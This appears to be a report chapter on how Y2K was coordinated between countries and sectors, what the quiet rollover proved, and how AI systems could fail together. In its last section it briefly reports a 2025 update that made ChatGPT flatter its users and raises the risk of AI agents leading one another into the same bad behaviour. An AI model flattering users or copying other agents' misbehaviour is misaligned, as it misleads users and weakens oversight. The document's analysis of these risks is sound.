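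The verdicts are reasonable. In under six months, Kind's staff persuaded federal agencies, states, hundreds of localities and the main industries to report in one format. They also checked rumours and kept the public informed. But the weekend was quiet, so the staff never had to cope with dozens of red reports at once or work out which reports had a common cause. They had little more to do on the leap day. The error GAO singles out from that day was in Louisiana's system for checking eligibility for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. The system was down for about ten hours because it did not recognise 29 February as a valid date. Louisiana said it had other ways to check and that nobody should have gone without care.

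## Coordinating between countries

The ICC relied on embassies and foreign governments for information about other countries, and the United States could not order those governments to repair their computers. Failures abroad could still hurt Americans. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that Venezuela, the largest foreign supplier of oil to the United States, was 9 to 15 months behind it in preparations, by Gartner's estimate. Other countries had similar worries about their own suppliers, but until that month no international body was coordinating the work across all sectors.

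### How the IYCC began

The World Bank had been running a Y2K outreach program since 1997. In December 1998 the Bank and the UN brought the Y2K officials of more than 120 countries to New York, with the Bank offering to pay travel costs for countries too poor to send anyone. Koskinen later said that probably half the delegates "weren't sure why they were there", according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. But the delegates agreed that someone needed to coordinate the scattered national and regional efforts. The IYCC opened in February 1999 with World Bank money and in-kind help from several governments. Its director was Bruce McConnell, who had been OMB's chief of information policy and technology. In June 1999 more than 170 countries sent delegates to a second UN meeting. The Senate committee thought nearly all of them had started a serious national effort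 by then.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) worked under the auspices of a UN working group on informatics, but its final report says it was never an official arm of the UN or the World Bank. The IYCC considered this an advantage, because its staff could approach governments with the backing of both institutions and without the delays that a more formal status might have caused. They still needed formal channels for some things, such as approving spending, and some institutions were much slower than others. By late 1999, people working on Y2K had learned to ask each institution for help once and go elsewhere if it showed little interest.

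### A staff of five and 170 coordinators

The IYCC had a staff of five, McConnell recalled in CIO's *Shared Problems, Shared Solutions*. Its budget was $1 million, according to Wolf's Reuters story *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000* (1999), while the ICC cost about fifty times as much. The IYCC therefore left the work to the national Y2K coordinators in more than 170 countries and concentrated on keeping them in touch. It emailed a bulletin to over 400 people about every ten days and ran 45 conferences in eight regions. Countries setting up Y2K offices in 1999 could copy methods that others had already tried, which the Senate committee thought had probably helped slow starters catch up.

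Planning for failures was harder. Neighbouring countries send engineers and generators after an earthquake, but McConnell warned the Senate committee in written testimony that a Y2K emergency would be "widespread and simultaneous", so the usual aid programs might not cope. Any country with spare engineers might need them at home. He therefore told countries to plan on looking after themselves, and the IYCC began arranging regional help desks. Australia and Japan, for example, had found experts in electricity generation who could talk foreign operators through a repair. One expert could advise several countries in a night if the phones still worked. As a last resort, the G8 governments, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the UN's emergency relief staff were prepared to help any country that could not cope alone.

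The IYCC also published forecasts, because McConnell believed that "in the absence of information, markets will assume the worst". It issued three reports, starting in September 1999. In the last, in December, it covered nine kinds of infrastructure and expected most to work about as well as usual in the first days of January, according to Government Executive. It saw a medium to high risk of errors in health services and government systems.

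### Banks, regulators and airlines

Financial regulators organised themselves in April 1998, ten months before the IYCC opened. They met in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Four international committees, covering banking, payment systems, insurance and securities, agreed there to form the Joint Year 2000 Council, according to BIS's *Joint Year 2000 Council*. Ernest Patrikis of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York chaired it. The Council issued guidance on testing and contingency planning, held regional meetings and built a worldwide database of Y2K contacts, according to BIS (1999).

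Patrikis also wanted to prod foreign telephone and power companies, which the regulators on his Council did not supervise, into posting their status on the Council's website. If a utility had posted nothing, he said, companies that relied on it should assume it might have a problem and plan around it (Computerworld). Under that rule, a utility could no longer protect its reputation by keeping quiet, as many American firms had done.

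Banks, securities firms and insurers formed their own body, the Global 2000 Coordinating Group, after finding that they were all asking the same questions in the same places. They planned to list the cities, countries and firms that were most important to global markets and most vulnerable, and then press them to improve, The Independent reported. The group wanted to publish the results of its survey of countries, but regulators feared that lenders would pull their money out of any country that did badly, according to American Banker's *Y2K Survey Raises Fears About Poor Countries*. After a meeting in London, the group published recommendations instead and urged financial firms to use its self-assessment form to disclose more about their own readiness.

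This was NERC's confidentiality problem on a larger scale. Lenders would have found the survey very useful, but a country that lost its foreign credit in 1999 would have had less money for repairs. The fear of losing credit was reasonable, since the IYCC noted that markets briefly worried about emerging economies in the third quarter of 1999. But withholding the survey left outsiders with less information, and the checks behind the regulators' assurances were uneven. In April 1999 GAO reported that regulators in France, Germany, Japan, Korea and Britain were assessing their institutions, though generally less extensively than American regulators.

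In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, worked with the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines. The IYCC credited them with a "glitch-free date change". That slightly overstates their success, because the FAA's wind-shear systems had problems and the Senate committee reported that air traffic radars in New Zealand kept working but lost their connections. Neither problem seems to have disrupted flights.

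Sector groups like these compiled detailed databases and usually kept them private for legal, commercial or security reasons. The IYCC thought the secrecy had mattered less than people supposed. Private information about the readiness of whole organisations, such as airports, was usually no better than public information and sometimes less accurate. Test results for individual medical devices were more useful, because they let people go straight to the equipment that needed attention.

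### The missile-warning centre in Colorado

The United States and Russia both had systems for detecting incoming missiles, and a date fault might have made one of them falsely show an attack. In early 1999 the US Department of Defense was considering inviting Russian and Chinese representatives to watch the rollover from monitoring stations in the United States. The United States and Russia later jointly ran the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, from 30 December 1999 to 15 January 2000.

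The Colorado centre was set up in case somebody misread a failure, while the other Y2K bodies tracked whether systems had failed. If a screen had shown a missile launch, staff from the two countries could have checked with each other before anyone acted on it. Readiness reports could not have given the same assurance, because neither government was likely to let the other inspect its warning software.

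Bosch, one of four independent reviewers of the IYCC's final report, points out in *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation* that governments cooperated on Y2K despite the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir, which might otherwise have made cooperation impossible. The shared deadline and the narrow, technical subject probably helped, since countries gave up little by sharing information about date faults.

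### The Global Status Watch

For the rollover, the IYCC built a public website called the Global Status Watch. Each national coordinator filled in a standard form, and the site showed a coloured indicator for energy, communications, finance, government services and transport in that country. Visitors could also see when each government had filed its report, according to Scout Archives' *Y2K Global Status Watch*. The 159 countries that took part reported before and after the date change.

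New Zealand would be the first industrialised country to reach 2000. Its aluminium smelter had provided the early warning in Thomas's story of the 1996 leap-year fault, but Clare Pinder, who directed the country's Y2K Readiness Commission, told Reuters that the sister plant in Tasmania had failed too, two hours later. Because New Zealand was first, people seeking news might overload its telecoms circuits with calls and visits to its website, so the IYCC planned to send web visitors to copies of the site in the United States and Europe.

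As midnight moved west, no country reported a yellow or red status, which surprised officials watching in Washington (Los Angeles Times' *Bug Watchers Scan Globe, Report All Systems Go*). By 3 January, 135 countries had sent "all green" reports, according to International Information Programs' *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K* (2000). A day later the IYCC had reports from 142 countries and knew of two outages. A temperature gauge had failed at an aluminium facility in Venezuela, and Rwanda's customs office had lost its computer system and expected to work by hand until March.

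The most useful warning of the weekend came through an international health team led by a British health service official. On Saturday 1 January, somebody in Scotland noticed that the automatic disinfecting feature on a Swedish company's kidney dialysis machine was not working properly, so one patient could have infected the next. The team picked this up, and by Sunday the IYCC had alerted its contacts around the world. The IYCC later said that nobody had reported an injury. On 4 January, Britain told the other coordinators that the fault did not appear to be a Y2K problem (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, 2000), though hospitals needed the warning either way.

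This is the clearest case in the Y2K record of people catching a fault in a shared component and warning its users in other countries within about a day. The warning worked because staff who knew the equipment passed on the make and the symptom. A colour-coded status indicator for Britain's health sector would have stayed green, because one faulty feature on one machine does not stop a health service from working.

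### Whether coordinators could predict the outcome

After the rollover, the IYCC said that national coordinators had "almost invariably" predicted the outcome better than outsiders. Outsiders had been more pessimistic. Jacquelyn Williams-Bridgers (1999), the State Department's inspector general, for example, told the Senate committee that about half of 161 countries were at medium or high risk of Y2K failures in telecoms, energy or transport. She based this on embassy reports and her staff's visits to 24 countries.

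Consultants had also made forecasts, and they disagreed. Howard Rubin, a computer scientist at Hunter College in New York, rated countries by how close they were to schedule, with 1.00 meaning on time. He gave the United States 0.87, Japan 0.85, Germany 0.84 and Russia 0.83. Gartner sorted countries into four tiers, with the United States in the first, Japan and Germany in the third and Russia in the fourth. It expected 15% of companies and agencies in the first tier to have at least one mission-critical failure, compared with 66% in the fourth. The Senate committee was somewhat sceptical of all such forecasts because most consultants would not reveal the client data behind them.

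The IYCC offered several reasons why the coordinators had done better:

- They would have to answer for a wrong prediction, and a public that they had misled would be harder to calm than one they had prepared. Most of them therefore leaned towards caution.
- They were closer to the facts. When people worried about Russian gas supplies, the Finnish gas company, which depended entirely on Russian gas, publicly and correctly dismissed the concern.
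- Outsiders were often working from information that was weeks or months old.
- Outsiders often did not ask what a "failure" would actually do, and with embedded chips it was often very little.

In a travel notice for Indonesia, the State Department warned that a long blackout in Jakarta and other big cities was a potentially serious problem. But the inspector general's staff, who had visited the state electricity company, concluded that a grid failure was unlikely. Officials there had told them that the company had nearly 80% more generating capacity than it needed.

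But the IYCC was judging its own network, and the coordinators had reviewed a draft of the report. The countries that were furthest behind also had a strong motive to sound ready, because many depended on foreign investors who might leave. The quiet rollover shows that the pessimists were wrong, but not that the coordinators had good information. Almost nothing serious failed anywhere, so a coordinator who had promised that all would be well without checking would have been as accurate as a careful one.

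The IYCC's own December forecast is better evidence, because in it the IYCC predicted that government services and health would do worse than other sectors. Most of the faults that countries later reported to it were in government services, with health next. McConnell admitted on 3 January that experts might have overestimated "by a little bit" how vulnerable infrastructure such as power grids was.

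### Whether they could count the faults

The Senate committee had a different complaint about self-reporting. Thirty-two countries, including Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway, had reported no incidents on the IYCC's website, although reliable news services had reported many. The committee thought that neither countries nor companies had any incentive to report such problems openly. Its own list of incidents can be set beside the International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000), published on 3 February:

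| Country | IYCC list | Examples from the Senate committee's list |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 87 minor glitches | hospital dialysis equipment, parking meters, Ikea's store cards |
| Japan | 47 glitches | ticket machines, mobile phones, nuclear plant monitoring |
| Norway | no entry | 7-Eleven tills, some cash machines, hospital X-ray machines |
| Germany | no entry | tills, an opera house's payroll, online banking in Cologne |
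| Britain | no entry | birth certificates dated 1900, shops' card terminals |
| Brazil | no entry | customs systems, toll booths, hospital appointments |

Sweden is very unlikely to have had 87 faults and Norway none. Sweden had what the IYCC called a comprehensive reporting system, and so did Japan. Japan's coordinator, Kaoru Ishikawa, told his colleagues on 4 January that institutions in even the remotest regions had to report any glitch that might be related to Y2K. McConnell replied that most other governments had probably asked to hear only about serious ones. Even Japan's total looks low, because the Senate committee's list includes 50 different problems at Japanese electronics firms alone.

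The committee's staff compiled its list partly from news reports, and they could not verify each incident or confirm that the date change had caused it. Some entries, such as a half-hour power cut in Nevada, may have had nothing to do with Y2K. The true number of faults must be well above the official counts, but nobody knows by how much.

The IYCC and the Senate committee can both be right, because predicting whether services will keep running is a different task from counting faults. A coordinator could find out whether the power would stay on by asking a handful of utilities, and everyone would see on 1 January whether the answer was correct. Counting faults required thousands of shops, hospitals and offices to report problems that most of them had already fixed, and nobody would notice if they didn't. On that same 4 January call, Japan said it had had no problems with the return to work,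 which could be true even though its reporting system was collecting dozens of minor glitches.

For most purposes the first task mattered more, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) did it well enough. But comparing faults that are minor in each country can help identify a shared one. The Senate committee's list includes blood gas analysers with date problems in Iran, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Sri Lanka, but it doesn't name the manufacturers, so a reader cannot tell whether several of the analysers came from the same one. The few entries that describe the product are much more informative. GAO had left open whether the unemployment phone lines in Florida and Kentucky ran on the same software. According to the IYCC, ten states used that system, but only those two had the fault, which was in custom code and was corrected with a software patch. The other eight states could have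 learned from that entry that they were probably safe.

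## What the quiet rollover shows, and what was kept

No country reported a serious disruption to an essential service over the rollover, but people still disagree about why. In 2002 Mussington described a continuing debate over whether the repairs had prevented catastrophic failures or the fears had been exaggerated.

### Judging preparations when little goes wrong

You would expect a quiet rollover if the threat was serious and the repairs worked, but also if the threat was slight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 1999 thought a serious threat and a slight one equally likely. They put the chance of a quiet night at 90% if the threat was serious, because of the repairs, and at 99% if it was slight. After a quiet night, their probability that the threat had been serious should fall only from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.495), or about 48%. The quiet night is strong evidence only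 against the pessimistic view that the repairs would fail.

Better evidence comes from what testers found before the date, what happened to systems that nobody repaired, and how countries that did much less work fared. Spending that turned out to be unnecessary can still have been sensible if nobody could have known that in time.

### The case that repairs prevented serious failures

In the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen told an interviewer that if repair work had stopped two years earlier, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January. He said banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed and payroll systems would have failed. He expected that telecoms and some power systems would have degraded over time. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped.

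The people who made these estimates had also run the repairs, but some tests support the estimates. Thomas describes how Chrysler closed an assembly plant in 1997 and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those, or about three controllers, had faults. Kraft still had to find those three, because it would have had to destroy food from any line it could not monitor.

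Finding a fault in a test does not show how much harm it would have done in use. Koskinen accepted that many small organisations had got by with late, improvised fixes. He argued that large ones could not have done so, since federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing systems as fast as they could in mid-1999.

The systems that nobody repaired are better evidence. Merchants who had not installed CyberCash's upgrade charged customers twice, and hospitals with old software sent Medicare claims dated 1900. The most harmful case Thomas describes was in Britain, where nine hospitals used a pathology system called PathLAN to help assess pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it calculated the women's dates of birth incorrectly. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests.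 Nobody realised until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. The software had worked for ten years, and it kept running after the date change.

The case for the repairs is therefore strong for systems that calculate with dates, such as those of banks, payroll offices and hospital laboratories, and weaker for power and telephone networks.

### The case that the threat was overestimated

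The economist Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the spending was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected. The best evidence is that countries that spent little or started late seem to have done about as well as the others.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center answered this argument with a spending index for 50 countries. It took the International Data Corporation's estimates of each country's Y2K costs in 1999 and divided them by the number of telephone lines, because nobody had good figures for the number of digital systems. These are some of the results, partly from a passage that Thomas reproduces:

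| Country | Estimated cost in 1999 | Telephone lines in 1997 | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | not given | not given | $318 |
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |
| Bulgaria | not given | not given | $2 |

The IYCC gave three explanations for the range. Countries that depended more on computers had more complicated, interconnected systems to fix, some countries' costs were easier to see than others', and late starters paid less for the same work. In 1996, repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few pennies. At four cents a line, a late starter would have paid between a twenty-fifth and a fiftieth of the 1996 price.

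This explains much of the gap, but the index covers only 1999, so it leaves out what the early starters had already spent. The gap in total spending was probably wider. The index also uses telephone lines as a crude proxy for computers.

Koskinen's favourite example of how late starters saved money was the lift. In 1997 or so, engineers assumed that lifts were at risk, and they needed about a year of testing to establish that they weren't. A country that started in 1999 could skip lifts. The early testers did not necessarily waste their money, because if everyone had waited, nobody would have known which equipment to ignore. But the example does suggest that the world could have spent less if firms had shared test results sooner.

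The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had expected more trouble abroad, and it offered four reasons why the forecasts might have been wrong:

- Forecasters lacked current information about other countries, and little was known about how automated their power and telephone networks were.
- Countries may have done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than forecasters assumed. Many also simply set their computers' clocks back.
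- Multinational companies fixed their own sites abroad early and had a strong influence on the countries around them.
- Countries that started too late for repairs made contingency plans, which worked better than expected. Many operators worked by hand or kept extra staff on duty.

Only the ignorance about automation implies that the threat itself was smaller than people thought. The other reasons are about preparation that outsiders had missed or underrated.

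According to Umpleby's *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, which reports on a conference of Y2K managers held in late January 2000, Italy had no national coordinator until late 1998. The coordinator then had no office, staff or budget for several months, and the first government-wide meeting took place in August or September 1999. But when he checked with the main utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies had apparently been working with them, and nobody had told the government. Anyone who counts Italy as a country that did little and still avoided serious problems is probably counting only what its government did.

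Setting clocks back left the fault in place, and the Senate committee thought most fixes abroad were of this kind. Comparisons made in January 2000 could therefore have made the late starters look better than they were. Gartner expected problems to peak in mid-2000, but by September GAO was writing about the Y2K challenge as a past event.

Quiggin's word "misdirected" fits some cases. Thomas recalls suppliers who refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements. Some repairs also caused failures. Thomas lists the loss of satellite intelligence at the rollover as the result of a faulty Y2K fix. In Manatee County, Florida, changes intended as Y2K fixes delayed correct utility bills for 20,000 customers by a month, according to the Senate committee. An Australian utility that had installed a replacement system could not issue accurate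 bills, ran out of money and needed a rescue by the state government.

Managers also had reasons to overspend. Koskinen pointed out that after a major failure, no executive could have defended himself by citing the money he had saved. He also said that no bank, power company or telephone company he knew of thought it could have done as well on half the money, though executives would have found it awkward to say otherwise.

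The threat was probably most exaggerated for embedded chips, since few of them turned out to depend on the date. Engineers learned this only by testing them. At the January conference that Umpleby describes, an annoyed member of the audience asked Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute why he had not told people that the grid would work. Weiss replied that he and his colleagues had been fairly confident, but "We might have missed something." Given what they knew in 1998, paying for the tests seems reasonable, even if a cheaper search would have found the same thing.

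### Operators and spare capacity

Some equipment failed, and the people running it coped. Umpleby reports that 80% of the failures discussed at the conference were insignificant, 16% caused brief interruptions to service and 4% caused significant ones. He doesn't say how many failures there were or who counted them, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Electricity is the clearest case. Some power equipment broke down on New Year's Eve, but customers kept their supply because other plants could cover the loss. According to one report, consumption that night was only a third of normal. In Russia and Ukraine, automatic systems at coal, oil and gas plants had Y2K problems, and staff ran the plants by hand. Thomas also lists reports of 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. Some of these shutdowns may have had other causes, because the Senate committee recorded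 only minor glitches, in non-safety systems, at seven nuclear plants. But if the total is right, the grids had a lot of spare capacity.

The IYCC concluded that infrastructure is connected but also resilient, because its operators are used to keeping services going through technical problems. That is fair, but conditions were unusually favourable. The rollover fell on a holiday weekend, many organisations had shut equipment down, and extra staff had spent months rehearsing. The same faults on a cold working day with normal demand would have left much less room for error.

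The ability to work by hand can also be lost. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel of company executives advising the US government, described this in its *Cross Sector Interdependencies and Risk Assessment Guidance* (2004). Organisations that had moved their work onto the internet kept their old procedures as a fallback, but over time the procedures went out of date, staff forgot how to use them, and the equipment they needed disappeared. Senior managers often still believed that they could go back.

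### Why the dependency maps remain untested

A dependency map supports conditional predictions, such as that a region's telephone exchanges will go down if it loses power for more than eight hours. This prediction can be tested only if a region loses power for that long. Since no sector suffered a large initial failure during the rollover, almost none of these predictions were tested, and the quiet rollover gives little evidence of whether the maps were accurate.

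Thomas says that failures did not cascade because the largest companies had repaired their systems and the interfaces between them, and because systems depended on each other less tightly than people had feared. The second explanation is one of the most popular lessons of Y2K, but the first weakens the evidence for it. If the big companies had fixed everything important, few failures were left that could spread, so nobody learned how far one would have gone.

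The small failures provide a little evidence about how accurate the maps were. Other plants covered for the broken power equipment, as a good map of the grid would have predicted, but demand was only a third of normal, so a poor map would probably have predicted the same. The telecoms drill of April 1999 was a better test because the utilities actually gave up part of their normal communications. To test a map properly, planners need exercises like that, or records of ordinary outages that show which services failed next and after how many hours.

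### What closed and what survived

The main Y2K bodies closed within months of the rollover. In its final report, the Senate committee warned of a risk in rapidly dismantling successful Y2K programs and dispersing the expertise they had built up.

The inventories outlasted the coordination bodies. According to GAO, Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K. The Environmental Protection Agency now had one that covered hardware, software and licences. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had made a small dependency map, recording its systems and their links to each other and to outside partners, and had already reused it in several projects.

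The Defense Department's "thin line" analysis was also worth keeping. Staff traced the path information took during a military mission, listed every system along it, and tested those systems together. The department said it would build computer security and infrastructure protection into its routine exercises. GAO collected these accounts from the agencies without checking them, so some may have been optimistic. The National Academies found little formal effort within the Air Force to use the Y2K work for related problems such as computer security, which one officer called "a fundamental flaw".

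Some contacts also survived. Federal and state technology chiefs informally agreed to keep cooperating, and the Department of Energy planned to continue working with Russian and Ukrainian nuclear plants. FEMA and the states were still evaluating the ICC's reporting software when the Senate committee published its final report. The UK government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), which Beckett presented to Parliament in April, lists the benefits and lessons of Britain's Y2K work in full.

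GAO mainly asked Congress for a federal chief information officer, a position that OMB's director had opposed. The Senate committee wanted the partnerships with industry to continue and thought something like the IYCC could be useful again. It also criticised Congress, where nine committees oversaw the 15 agencies that received money for protecting infrastructure and no committee was responsible for the whole subject.

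### Information-sharing centres

The nearest successors to the Y2K working groups are the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). In an ISAC, companies from one sector pool reports of threats and weaknesses. The idea came from Clinton's 1998 directive on infrastructure protection, and the financial sector's centre opened three months before the rollover, so ISACs were not an invention of the Y2K bodies. But the White House official in charge of infrastructure protection told GAO's meeting on the lessons of Y2K that he was using the same kind of partnership. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council listed the centres that existed by early 2004, including these:

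| Sector | Started | Led by | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | October 1999 | its own board | 57, with about half of US credit assets |
| Electricity | October 2000 | NERC | about 70% of US and Canadian power companies |
| Information technology | July 2001 | its own board | 20 companies |
| Oil and gas | November 2001 | American Petroleum Institute | 35 companies |
| Telecoms | January 2002 | National Communications System | about 22, with 90% of the market |

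The telecoms centre had operated since 1984 and became an official ISAC only in 2002, though GAO had already counted it as one in June 2000. NERC, the oil institute and the National Communications System had all reported to the ICC during the rollover, so companies were often dealing with organisations they already knew.

The ICC's practice of putting all the sectors in one building did not last. Four years after Y2K, and five months after the August 2003 blackout cut off power across the north-eastern United States, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council found that the private sectors had no national command centre for crises. It did not expect the government's operations centre to include them for another two years. Some sectors had no crisis plan, and nobody was testing the plans end to end across sectors. As a quick remedy, the council suggested an automated call list and an open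 telephone line for each sector. It had also reviewed 37 studies of how sectors depend on each other, and it asked for an index so that people could find and use them.

The government later tried organising the problem by function. In April 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created the year before within the Department of Homeland Security, published a list of 55 national critical functions, such as generating electricity, conducting elections and settling payments. A list like this could have helped with the CyberCash fault, which belonged to no single ICC desk but would have come under payments. Because the list covers functions rather than products, someone would still have to record which software each function relies on.

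The legal protection for sharing has been less stable. In 2000 Congress considered a bill on computer security information that its sponsors had modelled largely on the Y2K disclosure law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about computer threats. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it temporarily that November. The Department of Homeland Security had already closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025. Since 2006 that council had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in infrastructure without following the open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees.

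## How AI systems can fail together, and how that differs from a date fault

CISA's list of 55 functions includes settling payments. But a bank, its card processor and its accountants could all be using the same AI model, and nobody could tell from the list. A tracker of AI failures would have to record that missing layer. For each failure, it would need to know:

- which product went wrong, and which model and version it used
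- which company and data centre ran the model
- when the trouble started
- whether the product had stopped or was giving wrong answers

It would also need a normal error rate for comparison, as Visa had for double billings in 2000, because language models (the programs behind assistants like ChatGPT) make mistakes every day.

AI systems in different organisations can fail together in four main ways:

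- **Shared outages.** The company that runs a model, or the cloud data centre it uses, goes down, and everyone who relies on it loses service.
- **Faulty updates.** A provider changes a model or the software around it, and every customer gets the same fault.
- **Similar errors.** Different models, which companies have trained in similar ways on much of the same text, make the same mistakes.
- **Agents influencing one another.** AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, lead each other into the same bad behaviour.

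Shared outages and faulty updates are common-mode failures, in which one cause affects many AI systems at once. Systems can also make similar errors without sharing a component, much like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment, who made related mistakes in programs they wrote separately from the same specification. When agents interact, one can influence the next, and the effects can spread in a cascade.

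### Shared outages

Outages of shared services have already harmed several sectors at once. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of the three zones in Google's London cloud region. Services were disrupted for about six hours, and their users included banks, courts and hospitals, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. Google also blamed badly configured logic in an industrial controller, a type of device that Y2K engineers had spent years testing.

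AI companies depend on data centres too. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok, three of the best-known AI assistants, went down at about the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once.

Each company gave its own explanation. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and took 34 minutes to fix, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue and said its effects had ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

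Anthropic may have been one of those partners. In May it had signed a deal for more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Claude and Grok could therefore have failed for the same reason, but ITPro describes the deal as covering all of Colossus 1, in which case Grok was presumably running on other computers. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Xinhua reported the outages, nobody had confirmed a common cause.

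ITPro also reports a theory from users on X that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's routing error is a competing explanation, and an outsider would need traffic records to choose between them. Whichever is correct, this kind of overload is a real danger, because firms often plan to switch to a second AI provider if their first one fails. If many switch at once, they could overload it, much as the utilities congested their backup channels in the April 1999 drill.

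Cursor, a coding tool, also had problems that morning, even though it uses models from several companies. It blamed Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A firm that paid only for Cursor was therefore relying on Anthropic and SpaceXAI, and perhaps on a building in Memphis, without a contract with either company or the building's owner.

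AI outages seem to be getting more common. The research company Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of complaints on the website Downdetector. The leading AI platforms had six such days in the first three months of 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Claude alone accounted for 39 of the 51. The count treats each service separately and does not show how often several failed together.

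### Faulty updates

The best-known precedent, which did not involve AI, is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. A faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers that ran its protection software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix most of the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

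Microsoft had an update failure of its own on 12 November 2026, this time in services that it ran centrally. It blamed a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and capacity that was already low for an unrelated reason, Haranas reports. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* lists some of the effects:

- British police forces could not receive online crime reports.
- Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions might be late because the outage had hit health service email.
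- A European bond repurchase halted.

The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, and uninsured losses were probably larger. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the affected users, so AI companies share some suppliers with other companies.

Even a small mistake in an automated job can spread this way. In February 2026 the internet company Cloudflare ran a job to remove unused blocks of internet addresses. The job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block and withdrew about 1,100 of them before engineers reversed the change. The outage lasted six hours. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, noted that customers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source.

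A faulty AI update can be harder to spot than a date fault because the service may keep running while its answers get worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing the update three days later. Simon Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's admission that three infrastructure bugs "intermittently degraded Claude's response quality" between August and early September that year.

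By the ICC's definitions, Claude would have counted as green for most of those weeks. A firm that used it to check invoices might have let a few more errors through, and would have had trouble telling the extra errors from the usual ones. Neither case is known to have harmed several sectors. So far, the faulty updates that have done so were to ordinary software.

### Similar errors

Suppose that two firms use different models for the same job, and that each model fails in a share p of cases. Let r be the correlation between their failures, where 0 means that the failures are independent and 1 means that the models always fail together. The chance that both fail in a given case is

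p² + r·p(1 − p).

For two systems with the same error rate p, the chance that both fail is p² + rp(1 − p), where r is the correlation between their failures. This rearranges the standard definition of r, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives as (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)). If p is 5%, both systems fail in 0.25% of cases when r = 0 and in about 2.6% when r = 0.5, roughly ten times as often. When r = 0.5 and one system has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is more than half.

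The effect of correlated errors on backups is easy to underestimate. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several AI agents vote on each step of a task, with a target of 3.4 failures per million. It concludes that 11 agents with 5% error rates could meet the target even if r were about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake, because by the paper's own formula the group fails at a rate of at least r × p, where p is each agent's error rate. An r of only 0.01 would therefore produce at least 500 failures per million.

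Two studies give realistic values of r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested panels of models on reasoning problems. The error rates in these tests were not 5%, so the last column only shows what each r would mean at that rate:

| Pair being compared | Measured r | Both fail, if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
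| a leading model and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), as judges | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| leading models from different companies, as judges | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| models from different families, on reasoning | 0.47 | 2.5% |
| models from the same family, on reasoning | 0.52 | 2.7% |
| the same model run twice, on reasoning | 0.68 | 3.5% |

Switching to another company's model therefore helps, but usually much less than independence would.

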